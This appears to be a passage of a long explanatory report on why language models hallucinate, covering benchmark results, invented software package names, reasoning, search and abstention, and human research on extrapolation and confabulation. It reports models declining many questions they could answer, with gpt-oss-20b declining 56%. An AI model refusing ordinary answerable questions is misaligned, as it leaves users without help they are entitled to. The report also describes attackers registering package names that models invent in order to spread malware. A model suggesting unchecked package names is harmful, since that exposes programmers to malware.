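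By contrast, Google's newest model as of September 2026 was slightly less accurate than its predecessors but made about a fifth as many errors as Gemini 3 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4 and had an index of 13, which works out at roughly 53% of questions right and 40% wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the newest model got 50% right with a hallucination rate of 15%, which means it got between 7 and 8% of all questions wrong.

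If a model with Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge had declined questions at random until its wrong answers fell from 40% to 7.5%, its right answers would have fallen to about 10%. Argon still answered 50% correctly. Argon may know more than Gemini 3 Pro did, in which case it gave up more right answers than this comparison suggests, but it could hardly have been so selective without some internal sign of which answers were likely to be wrong. The result favours the view that models have such a sign and that training can help them use it better. It also fits the argument about incentives, although we can't tell from the scores what Google changed.

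In the same September comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a hallucination rate of 51%, so it answered about 19% of all questions wrongly. Its index was 43 and Argon's 42. The two models are about equally good if right and wrong answers count equally, but Argon is better when errors matter more, as when a pharmacist checks a dose. On the revised questions, Argon and the related Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rates of all, at 4%. Because the questions changed, it is unclear how much of Argon's fall from 15% to 4% is due to the model.

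The incentives are also changing a little. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. A third of that weight is for not hallucinating, though accuracy still counts for twice as much. Kalai and colleagues had asked for this kind of change to the main leaderboards.

### What size improves

A larger model can store more facts, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 owed its early lead in accuracy to its size and the amount of computation used in its pretraining. *KGHaluBench*, a test by Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), can show which errors size removes. They picked people, companies, paintings and other subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of about 118 million entries. They then asked 25 models for a short overview of each subject that included three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth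 and children.

An automatic filter first compared the overview with the subject's description on Wikipedia. If the two did not match, the model had got the subject itself wrong. If they did, further checks looked for each of the three facts.

Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of the overviews that the models attempted were about the wrong thing. Among large commercial models, the figure was 12%. The share of wrong facts fell much less, from about half to a little over a quarter. About 40% of the large models' overviews had exactly one fact wrong, which is hard to notice when everything around it is right. (These figures are somewhat too high as a measure of hallucination, because the test counts a fact that the model left out as wrong.)

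This is roughly what one would expect if missing facts were the main cause. Nearly every text about a thing mentions what it is, while the names of someone's children may appear in only one. The result also resembles the Bielik experiment, in which models recognised famous athletes long before they could describe them correctly.

Larger models do not necessarily guess less. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current AA-Omniscience leaderboard, at 8%. On the earlier questions, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for a model with a billion parameters. In its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI explains that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to determine whether it has enough to answer. These low rates are not evidence of good judgement, because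 a very small model can get one by declining almost every question.

### Invented software packages

Size and newer training have done less to reduce another kind of error, suggesting software packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from public registries. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register it and publish malware under it. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 invented packages, and Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts, about 40,000 per model, to five newer models.

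Churilov published results in May 2026 and revised them in November after checking every suspect name twice against the live registries. The table gives the revised rates. Its last column is the share of prompts where the model declined or returned no usable code.

| Model | Invented packages, as a share of those mentioned | No usable code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 18.8% |
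| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 31.5% |

The best model in the older study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2 is open, so at least one open model has caught up with the commercial ones, but the best rate has not improved in two years. The comparison may favor the new models, because the live checks lowered their rates by about a fifth, mostly by removing names wrongly counted as invented, and the 2024 figures had no such correction.

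Among Anthropic's models, the smaller Haiku invented fewer packages than Sonnet, and not because it declined more often. All five models invented packages more often for Python than for JavaScript. *Refusing the Impossible* found the reverse, but its prompts named components that don't exist. A model can therefore be easier to mislead about JavaScript packages than about Python ones, yet less likely to invent JavaScript packages on its own.

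All five models, built by four different companies, invented 104 package names in common. Independent random guesses would rarely coincide this often. Package names follow conventions, and models that learned these from similar text would extend them in similar ways. The overlap therefore fits the view that models reuse familiar patterns. Models invented 2 to 3% of the packages they mentioned in reply to real questions from the programmers' site Stack Overflow, but about 5% in reply to questions written by a language model. The Stack Overflow questions could be easier, or they could have been in the models' training data.

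None of the five models was the strongest of 2026, and Churilov ran the Claude models without extended reasoning and GPT-5.4-mini with the minimum reasoning setting. The study therefore gives a rate for quick answers from mid-range models, and the newest models may do better.

### What reasoning adds

Longer reasoning can't recover a fact that a model never stored, such as a person's birthday. But Calderon and colleagues found that leading models store many facts they can't recall directly, and writing down related facts first might help a model retrieve some of these. It might also reveal conflicts between the model's first answer and other information it has stored.

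DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 are the same size, but R1 reasons before it answers, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of reasoning. Robertson and colleagues report that V3 got the subject wrong in 25.7% of its overviews and R1 in 26.9%. The share of wrong facts was 35.9% for V3 and 33.5% for R1. Reasoning therefore made hardly any difference to these error rates. R1 also abstained less often, on 2.1% of questions compared with 5.7% for V3. The versions tested also differ in how recent their training data is, which could hide a small effect of reasoning in either direction.

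Raising Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from "high" to the maximum increased its accuracy on AA-Omniscience only from 77% to 79%, and the share of wrong answers stayed at 12 to 13%. This comparison doesn't show how the model would do without reasoning. Kalai and colleagues say that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier OpenAI models, especially when it reasons.

Whether a reasoning model admits ignorance seems to depend on other parts of its training. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini both reason before answering, but o4-mini answered nearly every SimpleQA question and GPT-5-mini declined more than half of them. General ability doesn't fully determine this either. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model without a reasoning mode, scored better on the index than Kimi K2 Thinking, which is stronger on most other tests.

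Reasoning helps most on questions whose answers can be worked out. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions, is half reasoning and half knowledge. With the most reasoning allowed, Claude Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions right and 58% of the knowledge questions, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra got 78% and 50%. The knowledge half might just be harder for everyone, but the gap is consistent with the o1 results, where unusual rules stopped being much of an obstacle once the model could reason at length. These results fit the pattern view for reasoning questions and the missing-facts view for knowledge questions.

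### What search adds

Search puts the missing fact into the prompt, and models use facts in the prompt well. When Hu and colleagues supplied profiles of two similar scientists, three of the four models almost stopped confusing them. Search should therefore remove most errors about published facts, if the model searches at the right moment, finds the right page and relies on it.

Deciding when to search takes the same judgement as deciding when to abstain. Jackson and colleagues point out that a poorly calibrated model will search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it does. Suppose a model searches only when it would otherwise have declined or given a partial answer, and the search always finds the right answer. The remaining errors are those the model was confident enough to make without searching. Under these assumptions, Claude 4.5 Haiku would get 78% of the AA-Omniscience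 questions right and GPT-5 only 51%, although GPT-5 answers more than twice as many correctly without search. Gemini 4 Argon would reach about 92% and GPT-6 Astra about 81%. A developer can avoid the problem by making the model search every time, but this makes answers slower and more expensive.

Finding the right page also takes knowledge. An acronym can have many meanings, and a model that can't identify a question's field may search for the wrong one. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason stored knowledge still matters for models that can search. The same difficulty would arise if a chatbot looked up PGGB.

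Search helps much less with a new combination. A model can look up when to carry in base nine, but it still has to apply the rule in every column. A worked example can help a model that has nearly learned the method, as one did for GPT-4 in base eight. Search could make the answer to an altered riddle worse, because it would most likely return the original riddle and its famous solution.

For questions about things that don't exist, a failed search is useful evidence. A single query to the registry would have caught nearly all the invented packages in Churilov's study. The remaining suggestions would not all have been safe, though. Within six months, someone had registered about 1% of the invented names, and at least 23 of the names models suggested had hosted malware at some point.

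Kalai and colleagues add that some questions can't be answered, however good a model's search and reasoning are. The model needs to abstain on those.

### The price of abstaining

A model that learns to abstain may also decline questions it could have answered. Gekhman and colleagues measured this when they relabelled their fine-tuning data, and it happens in commercial models too. In tests by Robertson and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b declined 56% of questions, GPT-5-mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%, although the prompt did not mention abstaining.

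Comparing GPT-5-mini with OpenAI's earlier small model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives a rough idea of the cost. These shares of all questions follow from the published rates:

| Model | Right subject | Wrong subject | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78% | 22% | under 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 4% | 50% |

If GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini know about the same amount, GPT-5-mini avoided 18 wrong overviews per 100 questions but also withheld 32 that would have been about the right subject. Someone looking for a starting point would probably prefer GPT-4.1-mini, while someone writing an obituary would probably prefer GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini may also know less than GPT-4.1-mini, in which case it withheld fewer than 32 good overviews.

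A model that often declines to answer can still be wrong when it does answer. When gpt-oss-20b answered, it got the subject wrong half the time. A model with more knowledge can decline less often without making more errors. The full GPT-5 declined only 10% of the questions and got the subject wrong in 8% of its overviews, about the same as GPT-5-mini.

*KGHaluBench* gives a generous one point out of three for declining a question. A program that declined every question would score about 33%, which is higher than the scores of six of the 25 models, including gpt-oss-20b. AA-Omniscience has the same weakness in a milder form. A program that always declined would have an index of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the first 36 models. When a model declines, Robertson and colleagues would prefer it to tell the user where to find the answer, which would make the refusal more useful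 without adding a guess.

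## The view that people extrapolate in a different way

Many cognitive scientists, and some of the people who build language models, think that humans have better ways of handling unfamiliar cases than the models do. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, said in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel from 25 November 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "super obvious".

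Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks the models are like a more extreme version of the first.

Others have been making similar claims for longer. The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and two colleagues wrote in 2019 that people learn in "fast and flexible ways that have not been emulated by machines". François Chollet, who devised the ARC grid puzzles, argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows, rather than how many skills it has.

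In this view, people need fewer examples than models to learn something, and they can apply what they have learned to cases further from those examples. The second claim matters more for explaining wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. Laboratory experiments can test both claims, because experimenters decide which examples people see.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum used a game to study how people can learn a rule from three or four examples when countless rules fit them. In the game, a simple computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more of the accepted numbers, picked at random, and judges which others the program would accept.

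Eight people played, and each rated 30 test numbers per round. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 a little higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that the program accepted only powers of two. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers close to these, but their ratings dropped below 50% for numbers more than two or three outside the range.

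The four numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 don't prove that the rule is "powers of two", since they are also all even. Tenenbaum's explanation is that people weigh many possible rules at once using Bayes' rule. The probability of a rule h given the examples X, written P(h | X), depends on how plausible the rule was beforehand (the prior) and how probable the examples would be if it were true (the likelihood). Suppose the rule covers |h| numbers. If the examples are random picks from those numbers, each has a probability of 1/|h|, so the likelihood of n examples is:

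P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

A rule's likelihood is zero if any example breaks it. Among the rules that fit, the one that covers the fewest numbers has the highest likelihood, and its advantage grows with every example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Six numbers up to 100 are powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and 50 are even. After the example 16, the likelihood of "powers of two" is 50/6, or about 8, times that of "even numbers". After all four examples it is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as high. These ratios don't include priors.

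The tutorial *The Number Game & the Size Principle* calls the intuition a "suspicious coincidence". If the program accepted every even number, four random picks would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries.

To judge a new number y, the model adds up the probabilities of all the rules that include it:

P(y is accepted | X) = sum of P(h | X) over every rule h that includes y

This step explains why people sometimes seem to follow a rule and sometimes to go by similarity. With 16, 8, 2 and 64, one rule has nearly all the probability, so the judgements are all or nothing. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, the smallest interval that fits runs from 16 to 23 and covers 8 numbers, while the interval from 15 to 24 covers 10. The smaller interval's likelihood is only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, times as high, so many overlapping intervals stay plausible and acceptance falls gradually with distance.

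Tenenbaum's model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that did not use the size of the rules accounted for 74%, and one that always used the smallest fitting rule accounted for 47%. The full model accounted for 98% in an experiment on learning new words, in which people saw, for example, three Dalmatians labelled "blickets" and picked out other blickets from photographs.

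However, the size principle alone doesn't explain why people choose "powers of two". The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only four numbers instead of six, so the four examples are (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times as likely under that rule. People ignore it because it is strange. Tenenbaum's model can't choose it because it isn't among the 5,083 rules he gave the model, nearly all of which are intervals, with the rest being simple properties such as odd, square or prime. The theory therefore explains how a person narrows down a good list of rules, but not how the person got that list.

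Bayes' rule also described how GPT-4 failed at ciphers, where it could produce a common sentence instead of the one that fitted the letters. The prior outweighed the evidence in that case, whereas here it rules out absurd answers. On this account, people and models could both rely on prior expectations but have different ones.

### Predicting beyond the range of the examples

The most direct experiments on human extrapolation have people learn how one quantity depends on another, then test them outside the range they learned. According to *Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"* (Schulz, 2019), researchers began this work in the 1960s to challenge the theory that people respond to a new case as they did to the closest earlier one. If that theory were right, people's predictions should stop changing once new cases lie beyond the last example.

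DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, tested 108 students at Purdue University. On each trial, a student saw a bar showing the dose of an unknown substance, from 0 to 100, and set the length of a second bar, from 0 to 250, to predict how much arousal it would cause. A third bar then showed the right answer. All 200 training doses were between 30 and 70. The answers followed a straight line for some students, an exponential curve for others, and for the rest a quadratic curve that rose and then fell:

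y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12

The students then made 45 predictions without feedback, 30 of them for doses below 30 or above 70. Inside the training range, they did almost as well on new doses as on old ones, with an average error of about 3 units. Outside it, most students' predictions were in the right direction and far beyond any answer they had seen, which the closest-example theory can't explain.

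On the quadratic, the 29 students who extrapolated at both ends of the scale made predictions much closer to a straight line than to the curve. They predicted 63 on average at the low end and 81 at the high end, while the true value is about 2 at both ends. The curve has a slope of −3.3 at a dose of 70, and a straight line continued from there would reach about 77 at a dose of 100.

In the model that fitted these results best, a learner finds the nearest training example, recalls its answer, and adds a correction based on the slope between neighbouring examples:

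prediction = yᵢ + (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ₋₁)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁) × (x − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the nearest trained dose and yᵢ is its answer. At the edge of the range, where a neighbour is missing, the model uses the edge example instead. The learner stores only associations, as in the closest-example theory, and builds the straight line when a new case requires it.

People differed a good deal in how they extrapolated. Five of the 36 students in the quadratic group extrapolated only at the low end, and two did not extrapolate at all but repeated answers they had learned. Neither training nor tests inside the training range had revealed this difference. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, found the same split between people who look for a rule and people who memorise examples, and linked it to working memory. Claims about how people extrapolate therefore apply to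 most people at best.

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, explain the pull towards straight lines by a prior, as in the number game, but over curves instead of sets of numbers. They use Gaussian processes, a statistical method that treats the points on an unknown curve as correlated random quantities. A formula called a kernel sets how strongly any two points are correlated. One common kernel depends only on how far apart the inputs are:

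K(x, x′) = θ₁² × exp(−(x − x′)²/θ₂²)

The constants θ₁ and θ₂ set the strength of the correlation and how quickly it fades with distance. With this kernel, a point far from all the examples is almost uncorrelated with them, so the prediction gradually returns to what the learner expected before seeing any data. The image classifiers in the Berkeley experiments similarly reverted to a default. With a kernel for straight lines, distant points stay correlated and the prediction keeps rising or falling.

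Lucas and colleagues combined several kernels, with prior weights of 8 for rising lines, 1 for falling lines, 0.1 for quadratic curves and 0.01 for other smooth curves. A rising line therefore starts with about 88% of the probability. They based these weights on how hard people find each type to learn and did not adjust them to fit the extrapolations. An extended version of the model also allows for several overlapping relationships. Its predictions for the 1997 experiment correlated with the students' predictions at 0.996 for the line, 0.982 for the exponential and 0.957 for the quadratic.

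Lucas and colleagues also show that every prior over curves corresponds to a kernel, and vice versa. Learning a rule and judging similarity can therefore be two descriptions of the same calculation in this kind of task, which weakens the common claim that people use rules while networks go by similarity.

The preference for rising lines can even override the evidence. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment by Kalish and others in which each person learned from the previous person's predictions. Whether a chain began with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points, it tended towards the same rising line through zero. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral thesis, reports that people fell back on prior knowledge when extrapolating even after they had learned the training function very well. Falling back on prior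 knowledge looks much like giving a default answer, except that in the 1997 experiment people's predictions still depended on the slope of the last examples.

People can also extrapolate patterns more complicated than straight lines. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2016) suggest that people build complicated curves from simple parts. For example, they might combine a steady rise with a repeating wave to describe a business that grows every year and peaks every summer. In the experiments, people preferred continuations built from such parts to other continuations, and they found curves built this way easier to predict. The same team developed the idea in *Compositional inductive biases in function learning*. An inductive bias is a learner's preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same examples equally well.

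Language models can also do more than copy the nearest example. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave Qwen-3 models pairs of inputs and outputs in the prompt and asked for the next output. As the number of pairs grew, the error of the 8-billion-parameter model approached that of a Gaussian process and was well below the error expected from repeating the nearest answer. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did better still. These errors cover all the test points, so they are weaker evidence about points outside the range of the examples.

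### Instructions in an invented language

Curves test how far people go in one direction, whereas language requires them to put known parts together in new ways. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, invented a language of seven words whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. Four of the words each stand for one colour. The other three are functions:

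| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | "dax fep" = red red red |
| blicket | Puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it | "wif blicket dax" = green red green |
| kiki | Swaps the parts before and after it | "dax kiki lug" = blue red |

Thirty people recruited online saw 14 examples, which covered the single colours, two uses of each function and a few combinations of functions. They then had to work out new instructions with the examples still on the screen. Every new instruction contained the word "zup", which people had seen only on its own, and some combined several functions. To see how functions combine, take "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The part before "kiki" means green red green and the part after it means blue. "Kiki" swaps the two parts, which gives blue green red green.

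People got 84.3% of the single-function instructions right and 76.0% of the combinations. A guess would almost never be right. On a sentence that was longer and needed more steps than any of the examples, 72.5% were correct. These figures leave out people who failed attention checks or did not master the examples. With everyone included, accuracy on the single functions was 72.0%.

Lake and colleagues gave the same 14 examples to recurrent neural networks, the standard design for such tasks before the Transformer. After about 700 passes through the examples, none of them got more than 2.5% of the new instructions right. The networks had no earlier training, whereas every participant was an adult who already spoke a language, so the comparison favours people less strongly than it seems to.

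People's errors show the assumptions they already had. About a quarter came from translating word by word, as if "fep" were another colour. When people got a "kiki" instruction wrong, they often kept the parts in their original order. Both habits suit many ordinary sentences, but here they produce well-formed rows of circles that are wrong.

In two further experiments, Lake and colleagues tested these habits with questions that had no right answer. They told people that "dax" means red and asked what "zup" means, with only red and blue available. Eighteen of 22 people chose a single blue circle, because they expected a new word to have a new meaning. Children similarly match an unknown word to the one object whose name they don't know. In the last experiment, people had no examples, yet 17 of 29 gave every word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words.

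Lake and colleagues argue that people can learn from two examples because of these biases. Someone who didn't break instructions into parts would have no basis for answering a new one. Like the preference for straight lines, the biases help people learn but also sometimes cause errors.

### A network that practised learning

Within the year, *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) contradicted the strong form of the claim that networks lack this ability. It reported a specially designed network that beat people on part of the same task, but did not settle whether a standard network could do it.

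Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, showed that a neural network could generalize systematically, much as people do. They trained an ordinary Transformer with only 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented language, instead of on one language. In every task, it read example instructions with their answers and then had to answer new ones. This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it had to work out the words' meanings from the examples it was given, as a chatbot does with examples in a prompt.

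The network from the best of ten training runs got everything right when it gave its most probable answer. The table shows its results when it picked answers at random according to their probabilities, which makes it easier to compare with a group of people. The human figures match those in the 2019 paper, so they apparently come from the same experiment.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
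| Correct when the answer is longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Word-by-word translations, as a share of errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Failures to swap, as a share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network resembles people partly by design. For some practice questions, Lake and Baroni gave it a wrong target answer, such as a word-by-word translation, at about the rate people make such errors. The close match in accuracy is therefore not independent evidence that the network thinks like a person. Its ability to infer the rules of a language absent from its training is the stronger result.

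Tests that use no human data give a cleaner comparison of training with and without meta-learning. Lake and Baroni trained the same type of network both ways. For meta-learning, they reshuffled the meanings of words during training. In one test, SCAN, the network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. It sees "jump" only on its own in training and must then follow commands such as "jump around right twice". In another, COGS, it translates sentences into logical formulas.

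| Test | Errors with ordinary training | Errors with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new words and combinations | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The design is the same in both columns, so it can't be what made the ordinary networks fail. This is strong evidence against the claim that networks of this kind can't recombine what they know.

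The meta-trained network can still extrapolate only so far. It got every answer wrong when SCAN required longer sequences of actions than those in training, and when COGS used more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the questions in that task differ from its examples. Distance from training therefore still causes errors, but the distance is now between kinds of task rather than individual questions.

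The result is also closely related to Tenenbaum's theory. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that training a network on many tasks in effect gives it a prior over tasks, and that this kind of learning is formally linked to Bayesian inference. Tenenbaum had to write his list of plausible rules by hand, but a network can acquire such a list through training. *Compositional-ARC (2025)* has since extended the method from invented languages to spatial puzzles.

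Meta-learning doesn't explain how people learn from so little practice. Participants took 23 minutes on average to learn the invented language and answer the questions, and they had not first trained on 100,000 other languages, as the network had. Lake and Baroni accept that their training procedure is not a realistic model of childhood. Their experiment shows that a network can match people's ability, but not that it can do so from the same amount of experience.

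### What people bring to a few examples

Adults who learn from a few examples draw on years of earlier learning. Lake and Baroni point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine functions, that they become better at learning words as they grow, and that mathematics, logic and programming take years of schooling. The invented language was designed not to translate easily into English, but the participants who inferred the meaning of "fep" from two examples had already used words such as "twice" and "backwards" for years.

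The same issue arises in vision, where people can see one object of an unfamiliar kind and draw convincing new examples of it. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a more ordinary explanation, in which a visual system that has already learned useful features needs only a quick adjustment to recognise a new category. But the paper also reports that people learned faster than the strongest networks in one such comparison, so this explanation does not yet fully account for the difference.

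Experience might also explain the preference for rising straight lines. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) examined functions that a language model generated to represent everyday relationships. About 75% were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and the linear ones mostly rose from near zero. A person who met relationships in these proportions would have good reason to expect a rising line through zero. The researchers trained a network on such problems and compared its extrapolations with people's. But language models learn from text written by people, so the proportions may reflect people's expectations as much as actual relationships in the world.

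The other possible source is evolution, which Sutskever thinks helps people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent eyesight, and Sutskever believes he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. He doesn't think evolution can explain how well people learn mathematics or programming, because both are too recent. He takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period", meaning a better general method of learning.

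Programming is new, but the abilities it draws on may not be, which weakens the argument. Someone who writes a first program already knows how to follow instructions, plan steps and use language, and evolution could have helped with any of these. Even if evolution did not help, the person has practised them since early childhood. Patel also pointed out that models already beat the average person at language, mathematics and coding. Sutskever replied that the average person is still better at learning them.

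That reply moves the argument from how well models perform to how much experience they need, where his case is stronger. A 15-year-old has encountered only a tiny fraction as much text as a model is trained on. Sutskever grants that the teenager knows much less than the model, but says the teenager knows it "much more deeply" and would not make some of the model's mistakes. If earlier experience is what makes people good at learning from a few examples, the advantage would have to come from the kind of experience, such as acting on the world and seeing what happens, or from what people manage to learn from it, rather than from the amount of text.

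## The view that people make the same kind of error

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, says people make the same kind of mistakes as language models. In a talk in Toronto, he said that hallucinations, or confabulations, are "exactly what people do, we do it all the time", according to a transcript in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks. Hinton used Marcus as an example, arguing that Marcus was confabulating when he said that language models have a limited understanding of language. Marcus calls the attack misguided. Sutskever, unlike Hinton, says a teenager would not make some of the mistakes that models make.

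A disputed opinion is a poor test case because the two men don't agree that it is false. Psychologists have studied clearer cases, in which people claim to know about something that doesn't exist or give reasons for a choice they didn't make.

Hinton's choice of word is part of the argument, because hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, while confabulating means producing a false memory and believing it. *confabulating instead of hallucinating in chatgpt and generative ai errors* (2023), a post on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas faculty site, uses "confabulation" rather than "hallucination" for language models' errors because they don't come from misperceiving the prompt. The term fits the invented meanings of PGGB well, but it fits the older translation systems less well because their output sometimes stopped depending on the German sentence, which is more like a failure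 of perception.

In medicine, confabulation is a symptom that can follow brain damage, especially from an aneurysm in an artery near the front of the brain. It also occurs in some dementias and with harmful alcohol use. Patients produce false memories, from small slips to surreal stories, without intending to deceive, and they often stay confident when someone shows them evidence to the contrary. This is probably the human error that looks most like a chatbot's, but it doesn't support the claim that everyone confabulates all the time. If it takes an illness to produce such errors, a healthy brain must normally prevent most of them. Hinton's case therefore depends on the experiments below, which all involved volunteers without brain damage.

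### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, gave 137 Canadian students a list of 150 people, events, books, scientific terms and products. Thirty of the items did not exist. The students rated how familiar each item was, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). On average, they rated 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones above 0.

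To separate knowledge from a general readiness to say yes, Paulhus and colleagues used a method from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of real items claimed) − z(share of invented items claimed)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A person who claims every item and a person who claims none both have a d′ of zero, because neither distinguishes real items from invented ones. The students' average rates give a d′ of about 0.5. Under the usual assumptions, this means a real item would feel more familiar than an invented one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

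The internal activity of the Polish Bielik models separated real athletes from invented ones more reliably than the students did with their own items. This doesn't show that the models are better at the task, because the items were different and the students had probably never seen many of their real ones before. Still, the students' sense of what they knew was far from reliable.

A student who rates an item 1 is also claiming very little. Nobody asked the students what the invented items meant, and some who claimed faint familiarity would presumably have admitted that they didn't know.

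People also respond to incentives. In a second experiment, students claimed to know less when the instructions warned that some items did not exist. In a third, all 76 students received the warning, but they claimed to know more when told to make a good impression than when told to be honest. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests that reward guessing, but here the reward is looking well informed.

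Showing off may not be the main reason people claim to know invented terms, however, and some may just be mistaken. Paulhus and colleagues found that students who claimed more also scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire. But Ludeke and Makransky, in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, compared 704 adults' descriptions of themselves with other evidence, such as ratings by people who knew them. They found minimal support for using the over-claiming questionnaire to measure misrepresentation.

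Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning found that people make such mistakes partly because they think they know the subject well. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, they asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance and about 15 financial terms, three of which were invented, including "annualized credit" and "pre-rated stocks". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms. The researchers' paper, *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, reports that this held regardless of how much people actually knew.

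The team then varied how knowledgeable people felt by giving some an easy quiz about famous American cities, some a hard quiz about obscure places, and others no quiz. Those who had taken the easy quiz were more likely to say they knew places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. The quiz contained nothing about Cashmere, so the feeling of expertise must have caused the extra claims.

OBHDP (2025), a journal's newsletter, summarises seven later studies by the same researchers. People were also more likely to claim to know an invented term, such as "reversed index", when it appeared among well-known terms like "bond" and "annuity" than among obscure ones like "hurdle rate". They seem to reason that because they know the subject, they probably know the term, which is a sensible guess when all the terms are real.

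### Explanations people only think they have

People also overestimate how well they understand ordinary objects. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, and afterward gave themselves lower ratings.

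People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who can't recall a capital has nothing to say, but someone asked about a zipper can picture it, name its parts and remember using it, none of which explains how the slider joins the teeth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also overestimate their understanding because they feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI.

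*The Rumsfeld Effect* found a similar divide. Its experiments tested whether people answered more consistently over time if they could put uncertain items in a "don't know" category. The option helped with factual knowledge but not with conceptual knowledge or questions of personal identity. So people may be good at noticing a missing fact, like a birthday, but poor at noticing a missing explanation.

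People become less confident in their explanations when they try to write them down, so their errors are most likely to go uncorrected in quick answers, before anyone asks for details.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

In Johansson, Hall and colleagues' *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when including every later sign of detection.

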